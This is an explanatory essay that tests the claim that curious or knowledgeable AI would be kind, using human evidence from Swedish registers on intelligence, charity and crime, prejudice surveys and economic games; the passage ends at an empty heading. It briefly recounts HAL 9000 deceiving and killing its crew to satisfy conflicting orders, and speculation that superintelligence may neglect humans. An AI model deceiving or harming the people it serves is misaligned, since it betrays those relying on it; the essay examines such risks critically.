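# Does greater knowledge or curiosity make agents kinder? Evidence from human populations

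## The claim and how human evidence could test it

Philosophers have long asked whether people who know more, or who want to know more, treat others better, and for about a century psychologists, economists and criminologists have collected data that bear on the question. Some AI developers now rely on the answer being yes. In July 2023 Elon Musk presented a new AI company, xAI, in a talk on Twitter. Its purpose was to build an AI at least as capable as a human being in order to understand the universe, and Musk argued that this purpose would also make the AI safe. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports his argument that the safest AI is one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Musk added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together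 are probably less interesting than humanity.

The two halves of that phrase rest on different arguments. The truth-seeking half is mostly a warning against making an AI lie. Musk likes to illustrate it with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to bring the astronauts to a monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, and it satisfies both by killing the crew. This argument is about stability and gives no reason to expect an AI to care about people. The hope that an AI would treat people well depends on the curiosity half. In remarks reported by Samaa TV, Musk described humans as more significant "data points" than gas, dust or asteroids, so an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep them.

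Musk still holds the view. He repeated it in a 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August and aired on 20 October, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report. In 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, Musk names truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important foundations for an AI, and expects a curious AI to foster humanity in order to see what becomes of it. A few minutes later, though, he says that an AI vastly cleverer than humans probably won't care about them, and will leave them alone much as humans leave chimpanzees to live in their forests. These two predictions are hard to reconcile. Fostering a species involves much more than ignoring it, and chimpanzees are endangered partly because people with nothing against them cleared the forests.

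Musk also seems to no longer rely on curiosity alone. In an interview from 1 December 2026, translated in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he wants people to instil freedom of thought, speech and action in AI as values, which would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads Musk as fairly unconcerned about human survival so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That reading seems a little too harsh given the December interview, where Musk's favourite future is that of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which powerful machines look after people.

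### Schmidhuber's earlier and cooler version

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on what he calls artificial curiosity since 1990, decades before xAI existed. He studies programs that set their own problems and earn reward for finding out how the world works. In a 2017 Scientific American essay, *Falling Walls*, he predicted what such programs will do once they far surpass us. Some would stay interested in living things, at least until they fully understood how life works, but most would turn to outer space, which has far more energy and material than the Earth's surface.

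The qualification about understanding limits how long AIs would stay interested in life. Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that AIs will want to understand life and their own origins but will lose interest once they do, as anyone would. In the long run, he expects them to be interested mainly in other AIs. He told an interviewer for BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that politicians are mostly interested in politicians and frogs in frogs, and that superintelligent AIs will likewise care more about one another than about humans or ants. He finds this reassuring because people are cleverer than ants but have not set out to kill them, and the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its humans.

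So Musk expects a lasting interest that protects, while Schmidhuber expects a passing interest followed by neglect at a safe distance. Schmidhuber also doesn't treat curiosity as a source of values. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that all attempts to make AI provably friendly "seem doomed" because users will give AIs many different goals, and that the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said that we let children play and explore, but punish them when they take a lens and burn ants. The child in this example is already curious, and the punishment comes from someone else who already thinks burning ants is wrong.

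Scott Alexander objected to Musk's plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, implies that intelligence alone does not determine what an agent wants. But whether minds that know more, or want to know more, tend to be kinder is also a factual question, and researchers have more data on humans than on any other minds.

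### Three routes from knowing to kindness

Musk links curiosity directly to good treatment. There are at least two other ways to link them, and it helps to distinguish them all because a study that supports one may provide no evidence about the others.

The simplest way knowledge could make people kinder is by revealing that someone needs help, which we can call the information route. A woman who learns that her neighbour is ill can bring her soup, and a shopper who finds out that a shirt came from a dangerous factory can buy a different one. In both cases, the person acts on the knowledge because of a concern they already had. Without that concern, the same knowledge is just as useful for doing harm, since a swindler also has to know what the neighbour needs and what frightens her.

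The reasoning route is more ambitious because it holds that thinking changes whom a person cares about. The philosopher Peter Singer set it out in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer argued that humans evolved to help kin and those who help them back, but they also live in groups where they must defend their conduct to others. "Because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so a defence that others can accept has to appeal to reasons that apply to everyone alike. People who begin to argue this way do not choose where the reasoning leads, and they will find it hard to explain why the reasons should stop at the family, the tribe or the nation. Singer concluded that they should not stop at the human species either.

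Singer's argument concerns what a reasoner will conclude, not whether the reasoner will act on it. Socrates makes a stronger claim in Plato's *Protagoras*, where he argues that nobody does wrong willingly. Everyone pursues what seems good to them, so a person who acts badly has made a mistake about what is good, and virtue is a kind of knowledge. Aristotle replied in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that this flatly contradicts what we see, since people often know the better course and take the worse one. If Aristotle is right, people can reason their way to a moral conclusion and still not act on it, and a study that measures only moral opinions will miss this.

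The interest route is Musk's own. An agent keeps something in existence because it finds it fascinating, which requires neither sympathy nor moral argument. What the agent keeps, and in what condition, depends on what it wants to find out. In 1844 hunters on the Icelandic island of Eldey killed the last known breeding pair of great auks for a dealer who wanted specimens. Collectors valued the bird more as it grew rarer, and their interest preserved a fair number of skins but did not keep the species alive.

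Human studies can test the information route best. An experimenter can tell a randomly chosen half of a group how their choices affect others and compare what the two halves do, or can offer the facts and see who would rather not look. Human studies can only partly test the reasoning route. Researchers can ask whether people who reason better, have more schooling, or teach ethics for a living behave better than others. But nearly all of these people cared about somebody before they ever reasoned about it, so even if reasoning widens their concern, we learn little about an agent that starts with none. The interest route is the hardest to study because no human has ever been in a superintelligence's position relative to humanity. The nearest cases are people who were curious about other people or animals in their power, and those cases are few and mostly historical.

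### Four traits, and a person who has only one of them

Loose talk about "smart" or "knowledgeable" agents runs together several qualities that research on people has to measure separately.

Cognitive ability, here also called intelligence, is what intelligence tests measure, mainly reasoning and problem-solving. A seventeen-year-old girl who left school early may solve puzzles quickly but read nothing and be curious about nothing. Knowledge is what a person has learned, as distinct from the ability or desire to learn it. After forty years, a taxi dispatcher may know every street in the city but have an average score on reasoning tests and no desire to learn more.

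Curiosity is the wish to gain information for its own sake. It can be a lasting trait or a temporary state that ends when the person learns the answer. A young child can be very curious while knowing little and still developing the ability to reason. Psychologists also distinguish the pleasure of finding things out from deprivation curiosity, the discomfort of not knowing. The difference may affect conduct, because someone in discomfort has a reason to hurry. "Epistemic drive" is a useful general term for a motive to understand or to find the truth, whether in a person or a machine.

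Scientific training is practice in particular methods, such as control groups, blind comparison and honest record-keeping. A dairy technician may have learned to sample milk blind and log every result faultlessly without being especially bright, widely informed or curious about why milk sours. This training also includes a code of conduct, so if trained scientists turn out to be honest, the reason may be the code rather than a love of truth.

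Intelligence, education, curiosity and knowledge go together to some extent in real populations. Bright children stay in school longer, curious ones learn more facts, and universities select for all four. We therefore can't tell from a finding about professors which of the four is responsible, and an AI developer who copies only one of them needs to know.

### Kindness and what researchers measure in its place

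Kindness is concern for others' welfare for their own sake. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it, with varying confidence, from prosocial behaviour, which is conduct that benefits others whatever its motive. Kindness and prosocial behaviour can occur separately: a businessman may pay for a hospital wing in order to see his name on it, and a bedridden woman may badly want to help her son but be unable to. Costly, anonymous gifts are better evidence of kindness than public ones, which is why economists take care to hide their subjects from one another.

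Honesty is separate from kindness. A cashier who always returns excess change may never give to charity, and a kind nurse may tell a frightened patient something untrue. Absence of aggression is also separate from kindness and much less demanding, since even a hermit who helps nobody can meet it by harming nobody. Of the two AIs Musk describes, the one that fosters humanity is prosocial, while the one that leaves us alone, as we might leave chimpanzees alone, is only unaggressive.

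Official crime records can also mislead, because they list only people whom the police caught and the courts convicted. If clever offenders get caught less often, ability will appear to be linked to good behaviour even where it only helps offenders avoid detection.

### How to read a correlation

Much of the human evidence comes as a correlation, written r, which expresses how closely two measures move together on a scale from -1 to 1. To see how large a given r is, one needs the standard deviation, the usual unit of spread in a population. On most IQ scales the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. To compute r, a researcher restates each person's two scores as distances from the average in standard deviations, $z_x$ and $z_y$, multiplies them, and averages the products over all n people:

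$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum z_x z_y$$

If people above the average on one measure are mostly above it on the other, the products are mostly positive and so is r.

Suppose that IQ and generosity correlate at r = 0.2, and that the generosity scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A straight-line prediction from IQ would then account for 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in generosity. For a person with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, the best guess at generosity would be 52 instead of 50. People with that IQ would still vary around 52 with a standard deviation of 9.8, barely less than the 10 of the whole population. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person with the higher IQ would be the more generous one in about 56 of every 100 randomly chosen pairs.

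With such a link, people with an IQ of 130 would average 8 points more on the generosity scale than people with an IQ of 70, and a charity or a court that deals with thousands of people would notice the difference. But a correlation this size is a poor guide to how generous any single agent will be, and the claim about AI concerns one agent or a handful.

A correlation between ability and good conduct could also come from a confounder, a third factor that affects both. For example, children of prosperous parents tend to score higher on tests, and they also have more to give and fewer reasons to steal. Prosperity alone could then produce the correlation, even if ability had no effect on conduct.

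One remedy is to compare members of the same family. Write a person's conduct as the sum of an effect of ability (b times the test score x), a family part f that siblings share, and a remainder e that is the person's own. For two brothers,

$$y_1 - y_2 = b(x_1 - x_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

and f has dropped out. Whatever the brothers have in common, such as their parents' income and the neighbourhood, can no longer explain why the brighter one behaves differently. If the correlation of 0.2 in the whole population corresponded to a much weaker link between brothers, shared background would be the first suspect. It would not be the only one, because errors in the test scores weigh more heavily in differences between brothers and push the estimate towards zero. And the method does nothing about causes that brothers don't share. A head injury can lower one boy's score and also make him violent.

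Controlling for a third factor is sometimes a mistake, as income shows. Parents' income is a confounder, but a person's own adult income is partly a result of ability. It may therefore be one way ability increases giving, since people who earn more can give more. Researchers should not control for adult income if they want to know whether able people give more in total, but they should compare people with the same income if they want to know whether able people are kinder. The second comparison is more relevant to AI, because earning more will not make an AI kinder.

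Experiments avoid most of these difficulties because researchers choose at random who receives the information or the prompt to be curious, so who receives it is unrelated to family background. Researchers can give people facts or raise their curiosity for an hour this way, but they can't raise anyone's IQ by thirty points, so the evidence on cognitive ability will stay mostly correlational.

### What would count for the claim, and what against it

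The claim can be read as a tendency, meaning that agents with more knowledge or curiosity are kinder on average, or as a guarantee, meaning that enough of either will make an agent kind. A single well-documented case of a brilliant and intensely curious person doing deliberate harm refutes the guarantee but not the tendency. Data from a register of a million people can establish the tendency but can't help establish the guarantee. Musk's word "safest" literally means only safer than other designs, but anyone who proposed relying on curiosity instead of other protections would need something close to the guarantee.

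The strongest support for the tendency would be a positive link between knowledge or curiosity and kindness that holds when siblings are compared, and when giving requires sacrifice and nobody is watching. Kindness should also increase when experimenters raise the knowledge or curiosity of randomly chosen people. It would also help if the most knowledgeable or curious people were even kinder than those just below them, because AI developers care about the top of the range.

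It would count against the tendency if the link disappeared when siblings were compared, or if able people cooperated only when they benefited from it. It would also count against it if people preferred not to learn how their choices hurt others even when they could easily find out, or if academic ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues in other departments. The claim about curiosity would be weakened if curious people treated others well only when discovery required the same behavior.

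Results may also differ by outcome. Suppose that more intelligent people commit fewer violent crimes but give no more to strangers than other people with the same income. That would lend some support to the hope that an intelligent agent will avoid harming others, but not to the hope that it will help them.

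## Cognitive ability, giving and crime in population records

Swedish records let researchers test, on most of a generation of men, whether people with higher cognitive ability help others more and whether they harm others less. For decades, nearly every Swedish man took an intelligence test when he enlisted for military service. Every resident also has a personal identity number, which lets researchers link a man's test score at eighteen to his later tax records, court convictions and voting.

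Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, did this for 1.2 million people, nearly all of them men born between 1951 and 1979. Only severe disability exempted a man from enlistment, and more than 90% of each year's cohort took part. The enlistment test covered logic, verbal ability, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Recruits had reason to try hard because high scorers got more attractive positions. The military converted the results to a nine-point scale, where two points equal one standard deviation. A score of 5 corresponds to an IQ of about 100, a 1 to an IQ below 76, and a 9 to an IQ above 126.

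Elinder and Erixson then looked at whether the men, in middle age, gave to charity, voted and had an eco-friendly car. A man counted as a giver if the tax register showed at least one gift of 200 kronor (about 20 dollars) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. He counted as a voter if he voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and as having an eco-friendly car if anyone in his household owned one that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007 and 2015.

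Men with higher cognitive ability did more of all three. The first column below shows the published increase for each standard deviation of ability, as Erixson gives it in Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*. The other two columns come from the working paper by Elinder and Erixson, whose overall percentages differ from the published ones by at most one percentage point.

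| Outcome | Relative increase, all men | Percentage points, all men | Relative increase within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to charity | 40% | 7.1 | 26% |
| Voting | 31% | 12.8 | 11% |
| Eco-friendly car | 14% | 1.7 | 13% |

The relative increases make the effects sound larger than they are. The working paper reports a 41% increase in giving, or 7.1 percentage points, which implies a base rate of about 17.3%. So about 17 in every 100 men of average ability had made a recorded gift, compared with about 24 in every 100 men one standard deviation above average. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19, so ability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in who gave.

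Among the roughly 3,200 women who had enlisted voluntarily, a standard deviation of ability added 6.8 percentage points to the chance of giving, almost the same as for men. The relative increase was smaller than for men, at 22%, because a larger share of the women gave (about 31%). The difference in giving between these women and the men was as large as the difference between men two standard deviations apart in ability, although women who volunteer for military service may not be typical.

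Giving rose at every step of the nine-point scale. Men with the top score were more than twice as likely to give as men with an average score, and more than five times as likely as men with the lowest. The link therefore doesn't fade near the top, at least up to an IQ of about 126, above which everyone gets the same score.

### Comparing twins

Some of this link comes from upbringing, since clever parents may also teach their sons to give and vote. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared twin brothers. The published version has 5,786 pairs, according to *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026), while the working paper has 5,890. Twins share a pregnancy and usually a home and school, so comparing them controls for more of their shared background than comparing ordinary brothers would.

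When the twins were compared as individuals, a standard deviation of ability was associated with 7.6 percentage points more giving. Within pairs, the difference was 4.7 points. The link with voting shrank much more, from 12.9 points to 4.8, so most of it seems to come from factors that twins share. The estimate for cars hardly changed but was imprecise, and Petrova reports that it was no longer statistically significant in the published version.

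The association that remains within twin pairs may not be an effect of ability. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth, which doesn't distinguish identical from fraternal twins. Fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so genetic differences could still make one brother both cleverer and more generous. An illness or a different set of friends could do the same. The registers also have no measure of empathy, though they include a psychologist's rating of each recruit's emotional stability, persistence, sociability and willingness to take responsibility. Within pairs, this rating predicted none of the three outcomes.

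Comparing people with their earlier selves also rules out differences in family background, since a person's upbringing doesn't change. Elinder and Erixson cite a study in which Russell James followed elderly Americans and found that they gave less to charity as their cognitive ability declined. But people in cognitive decline may lose track of their donations without caring any less about the recipients.

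### Whether these outcomes measure kindness

Elinder and Erixson claim only that the three behaviours have prosocial elements, not that they are mainly prosocial. Voting seems the weakest evidence of kindness. People vote for parties that will cut their own taxes as well as for parties that will help strangers. Fewer than half of eligible voters in Sweden took part in the 2009 European election, so those who did were probably the ones who follow politics. A cleaner car benefits everyone who breathes the air around it, but the car might belong to the man's wife, and for part of the period the Swedish state paid private buyers of green cars 10,000 kronor.

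Income does not explain the link between cognitive ability and giving, which favours the claim that able people are kinder and not just richer. Erixson calls this result surprising, though he found that education plays an important role in the link. But a man counted as a giver if he donated 200 kronor in four years, which almost any man with a job could afford, so income was unlikely to affect who counted. Elinder and Erixson did find similar associations when they defined giving in other ways, including by the amount donated.

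The tax register also includes only donors who gave the charity their identity number, which made them eligible for a tax reduction once their gifts reached 2,000 kronor in a year. The reduction probably did not motivate many of them, because gifts cluster at 2,400 kronor, the yearly total of a 200-kronor monthly donation, rather than at 2,000. The larger problem is that the register captures only 47% of the gifts to approved charities. The rest includes bequests, donations from organisations, small gifts, and anonymous gifts, and the anonymous ones would be the best evidence of kindness.

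The tax register also misses help that doesn't pass through an organisation. A man who drives his neighbour to hospital every week doesn't appear in it, though he may be kinder than a man with a standing order to UNICEF, who does. Such informal help may follow a different pattern. *Learning to give* (2026) compares siblings in Wisconsin using a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic differences that predict how long people stay in school. People with higher scores were more likely to volunteer, donate to charity and give blood, but not clearly more likely to help others informally. Even for organised giving, the score explained only about 2% of the variation. Part of the Swedish link may therefore arise because educated people get used to dealing with institutions, which brings them into contact with charities and polling stations.

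Asking people about their motives avoids this problem but relies on their honesty. Elinder and Erixson had survey answers in which 581 of the enlisted men rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic on average, so differences in ability accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers could not check whether the men who called themselves altruistic were the ones who gave, because of their agreement with the respondents.

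The worldwide figure is smaller. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about their altruism, patience, trust and other preferences. Instead of testing intelligence, they asked people to rate their own skill at mathematics, and they found a link of 0.04 between this rating and altruism. Elinder and Erixson suggest that the crude measure may explain part of the difference, but the same question gave 0.11 in their Swedish survey. Most of the gap must have another source, perhaps chance in a sample of 581 or something particular to Sweden. Falk and colleagues note that links between ability and preferences differ somewhat from country to country.

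Self-rated mathematics correlated at only 0.40 with the real test, so if it predicted altruism purely because it reflects ability, the link should have been about 0.06 (0.40 times 0.15) rather than 0.11. A likely reason for the excess is that people who rate themselves highly on one question also do so on the next. The same habit could inflate the result of *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2019), in which 518 undergraduates took a reasoning test and completed several questionnaires. Students who reasoned better reported helping others more, and their answers about empathic concern, perspective-taking and the importance of being moral could account for the link. This would support the claim fairly directly if the students described themselves accurately.

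One survey found no clear relationship between IQ and charity. In *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, a report for the website Clearer Thinking, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 662 people how much they had given to charity in the past year and how many hours they had volunteered in the past three months. The correlations with IQ were 0.01 and -0.06. The margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the result for donations is hard to reconcile with the Swedish figure of 0.19. However, a few very large donations can distort a correlation based on dollars, and people may not remember how much they gave, whereas the Swedish figure depends only on whether a man gave. The Swedish registers are therefore much better evidence on whether able people give at all. Whether they make larger sacrifices is less clear, and laboratory games, in which giving reduces the player's own payoff, have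 had mixed results.

### Ability and criminal convictions

The link with crime is stronger. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. They counted convictions up to 2009 for offences such as assault, robbery, threats and homicide, but not sexual offences. Men with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 on the nine-point ability scale, compared with 5.2 for other men, a difference of about 10 IQ points.

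Frisell and colleagues used a model in which men's unobserved propensity to violent crime follows a bell curve and courts convict those above a cut-off. Each extra point of ability lowered the propensity by 0.19 of a standard deviation, but by only 0.10 between full brothers. The full brothers in the study had a 6.6% risk of conviction. If a man with that risk had scored one standard deviation (two points) higher, his risk would have been about 3.0% on the first estimate and 4.4% on the second.

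The study also included half-brothers, and the link was weaker between brothers who shared more of their background. It was 0.16 between half-brothers who grew up apart, 0.13 between those who grew up together and 0.10 between full brothers. Errors in the test would cause some of this drop even if background had no effect, but Frisell and colleagues calculated that the test would have to be implausibly unreliable to explain all of it. So something in the family contributes both to low scores and to violence. It is probably not just money, because adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size barely changed the original estimate. Frisell and colleagues suggest that it may be the way parents raise their children.

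Brothers can also differ in impulsiveness, and the study can't separate impulsiveness from ability. It also doesn't fully control for genetic causes, which seem to be involved. PsyPost's *Sons' intelligence linked to fathers' criminal history* (2014) describes Swedish data on over a million men in which sons of fathers with criminal records had lower cognitive ability. The researchers attributed this to genes that father and son share rather than to anything the father did.

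*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) compared the army test scores of Finnish men born in 1987 with official records of nine kinds of offending. Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, quotes the main result that, among the 21,513 men tested, those in the bottom three of nine ability categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as those in the top three. As a reader of Thompson's blog pointed out, the army did not test men who were exempt or had chosen civilian service, so the sample probably contains few men of very low ability.

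Offending mostly fell in a straight line as ability rose, but there was a slight upturn among the most able. The upturn is interesting because a highly capable AI would be at that end of the range, but it is too small to support a strong conclusion. The Swedish data show no such upturn for violence, and the model of Frisell and colleagues slightly overestimated convictions among the highest scorers. Very able people do not seem to be colder either. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (2020) cites a meta-analysis that found a weak tendency for psychopaths to be less intelligent, contrary to what early theorists thought.

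Some clinical studies that Frisell and colleagues mention suggest that, among people with a psychopathic personality, the more intelligent may be more violent. If that holds up, it fits the idea that intelligence helps people do whatever they already want to do.

White-collar crime is the largest gap in this evidence. An embezzler needs a job with access to other people's money, and able people more often have such jobs, so this kind of crime could well be more common among them. The register data are not enough to tell. *Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) covers police charges against Norwegians born between 1977 and 1981 but leaves out economic offences because there were too few to analyse. None of these people was older than 27 when the data ended, which is younger than the typical embezzler.

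### Why able men have fewer convictions

After adjusting for family background, Galloway and Pudney found that the risk of a first charge for serious theft was about 9 times as high in the highest-risk ability group as in the lowest-risk one. The ratio was about 8 for violence and nearly 5 for alcohol offences. They also showed that such a pattern could arise among people who care only about themselves.

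In their model a youth decides whether to commit a crime by comparing the value of staying honest, V(0), with the value of the crime, V(1):

$$V(0) = u(B) + \beta W_2$$

$$V(1) = (1-\pi)\,[u(B+r) + \beta W_1] + \pi\,[u(B+r-P) + \beta W_0]$$

Here u is the satisfaction he gets from income, B is his legal income, r is what the crime brings in, π is the chance that the police catch him and P is the penalty. W₂ is the value of his adult life after an honest youth, W₁ is its value after an undetected crime and W₀ is its value after a crime that left him with a criminal record. β is how much he cares about the future. Crime takes time away from school and a record hurts his job prospects, so W₂ is larger than W₁, and W₁ is larger than W₀. Both gaps will usually be wider for an able youth, who has more to gain from schooling and a good job. The able youth therefore stays honest more often, even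 though neither equation has a term for the victim.

Job prospects matter less in a drunken fight than in a burglary, and self-control may be a better explanation for the fight. Thompson notes that people who score low on intelligence tests tend to act more impulsively. Someone who doesn't stop to think about prison may also not stop to think about injuring another person. But self-control is different from concern for others, and it also helps people commit frauds that take patience.

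The police may also catch able offenders less often. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection, so if the police caught the least able violent offenders twice as often as the most able, the true difference in Norway would be fourfold rather than eightfold. Detection could explain the whole difference only if they caught the least able about eight times as often, which seems unlikely. Galloway and Pudney cite a direct test, in which Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva compared young New Zealanders whom the police had caught with others who admitted to similar amounts of delinquency but had not been caught. Those who had been caught were no less intelligent than the others, and both groups scored lower than youths who admitted to no delinquency. This comparison relies on clever delinquents answering surveys truthfully. Frisell and colleagues still think that detection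 explains part of the Swedish link, since less able offenders may be easier to identify and may fare worse under interrogation.

Most of the link therefore seems to reflect real differences in behaviour, but better prospects and self-control could produce these differences without kindness. The differences also concern a small minority of men. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) state their main finding in their title, *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*. We can learn very little from conviction rates about how the other 99% of Swedes treat one another.

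### Prejudice

Surveys of prejudice come closer to measuring how people regard others. They also help test the reasoning route, because if Singer is right, people who reason better should extend their concern more widely. Some evidence seems to support this. A meta-analysis by Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015), *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice*, found that people with higher cognitive ability expressed less prejudice, with an average correlation of about -0.2. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, which covers 15,874 people in Britain, also links lower intelligence in childhood to more racism in adulthood, mostly through socially conservative views.

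Research on prejudice has mostly asked about groups that conservatives tend to like less than liberals do, such as ethnic minorities and gay people. If people with higher cognitive ability are more often liberal, they will look less prejudiced on these questions whether or not they are more tolerant in general. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, therefore examined verbal ability and feelings about 24 varied groups in a representative sample of 5,914 Americans.

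As in earlier research, people with lower cognitive ability were more negative about atheists, gay people and ethnic minorities. But Christian fundamentalists, big business, the Tea Party and the military were viewed more negatively by people with higher ability, according to Pacific Standard's *Trump Supporters Are Prejudiced—and So Are You*. When Brandt and Crawford compared how strongly people favoured some groups over others, people with higher and lower ability were about equally biased.

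These dislikes are arguably not equivalent. Americans see the groups that able people disliked, such as Christian fundamentalists, as conservative and as a matter of choice, and there is a better case for judging people by a movement they joined than by the colour of their skin. Big business and the military can also protect themselves better than most minorities can. So able people's slightly lower hostility towards ethnic minorities is a real benefit to those minorities, even if it comes with slightly more hostility towards other groups. But this pattern isn't what one would expect if better reasoning widened people's concern to include everyone.

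## Cognitive ability in economic games and cheating tests

The giving in the Swedish registers was neither anonymous nor necessarily costly. In economic games, researchers can hide the giver's identity, set the cost of a gift and decide whether the recipient can reciprocate. In the simplest one, the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who must accept the decision. Someone who cared only about money would keep all of it, but according to *Overemphasized “g”*, only about 40% of people do.

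In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the first player's four possible payoffs, labeled with the letters game theorists use.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| First player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But both players earn more if they both cooperate (3 each) than if they both defect (1 each). In a single anonymous round, cooperating is a kind of gift, because it lowers the player's own payoff by 1 or 2 and raises the other player's by 3 or 4.

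This changes when the same two people keep playing. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another one, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, after which they defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating can expect to earn R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P from then on. Cooperation pays at least as well if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

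With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the chance of another round is 0.75, cooperating earns 12 on average and defecting earns 8. If the chance is 0.25, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3.

A completely selfish player has good reason to cooperate in a long game and none in a single round. If ability makes people care more about others, able players should be more generous even when they play only once. If it only makes them better at pursuing their own gain, they should cooperate more in long games but not in single rounds.

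### Games that people play once

Single-round experiments have produced results in both directions. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play once with the payoffs in the table against someone they never met. The players then took a reasoning test. Of those who scored at or below the median, 53% had cooperated, compared with 37% of those above it. That gap could easily be chance with groups of 38 and 30 people, but the link was barely statistically significant when Kanazawa and Fontaine used the exact scores.

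Kanazawa and Fontaine explain this by evolution. Our ancestors rarely dealt with anyone anonymously, so people find it hard to believe that nobody will ever find out what they chose, though abler people find it easier. To test the idea, they showed half of the players a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game and sometimes looked into the camera. Of these players, 56% cooperated, compared with 35% of those who faced a blank screen. The video seemed to affect mainly the lower scorers, though the difference between its effects on lower and higher scorers was not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, the less able players cooperated more because they treated a single round as if it were part of a longer relationship, not because they were kinder.

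Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2012), in *Too smart to be selfish?*, found both positive and negative links between cognitive ability and generosity in the same students. They ran dictator games at Rutgers University in Camden and obtained the university grades of 185 players and the scores of 86 on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Players with higher maths scores kept less of their $10, while players with higher grades kept more. Verbal scores made no difference. The students also made nine choices about sums of around ten cents, in which those with higher grades were more generous.

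Chen and colleagues point out that grades depend on motivation as well as ability, so they trust the SAT result more. But that doesn't explain why students with good grades would be selfish with ten dollars but generous with ten cents. The links were also weak. Before adjustments, the correlation with the amount kept was −0.19 for maths scores and 0.13 for grades, and neither was statistically significant by the usual standard.

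A third experiment found no clear link between ability and giving. Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is “Behavioral”?*, let 81 final-year pupils at a Chilean school give away up to 200 pesos, about 40 cents. Pupils with better maths scores were slightly less selfish and pupils with better verbal scores slightly more selfish, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, call the evidence on ability and giving "sparse and far from univocal".

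Small samples probably explain much of the disagreement between these results. With 81 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.22, so the Chilean result is compatible with both the Swedish figure of 0.19 and a slightly negative link. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandstätter and Güth that found a correlation of −0.29 between test scores and dictator giving, but the published significance level implies that only about 50 people took part. A good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1 would require almost 800. When many small studies test for a link that is weak or absent, some will find a positive correlation and others a negative one.

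Giving in games may also differ from giving to charity because the recipient in these experiments is usually another student from the same place, who is no poorer than the giver. A kind person might well see no point in giving that student four dollars, yet pay for a stranger's malaria treatment.

The clearest evidence that some able people are selfish comes from Japan. In *In search of Homo economicus*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2014) looked for people who behave like the purely self-interested agent in economics textbooks. Of 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs, 31 (7%) met the definition, which Discover explains as maximising their own payoff in both the dictator game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. PsyPost quotes the finding that these people scored higher on intelligence than the other groups and were less impulsive than even the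 consistent cooperators.

So ability doesn't guarantee generosity, though it could still make people more generous on average. Even if all 31 people had been in the top quarter of the sample for intelligence, they would have made up only 28% of that quarter.

### Games that people repeat

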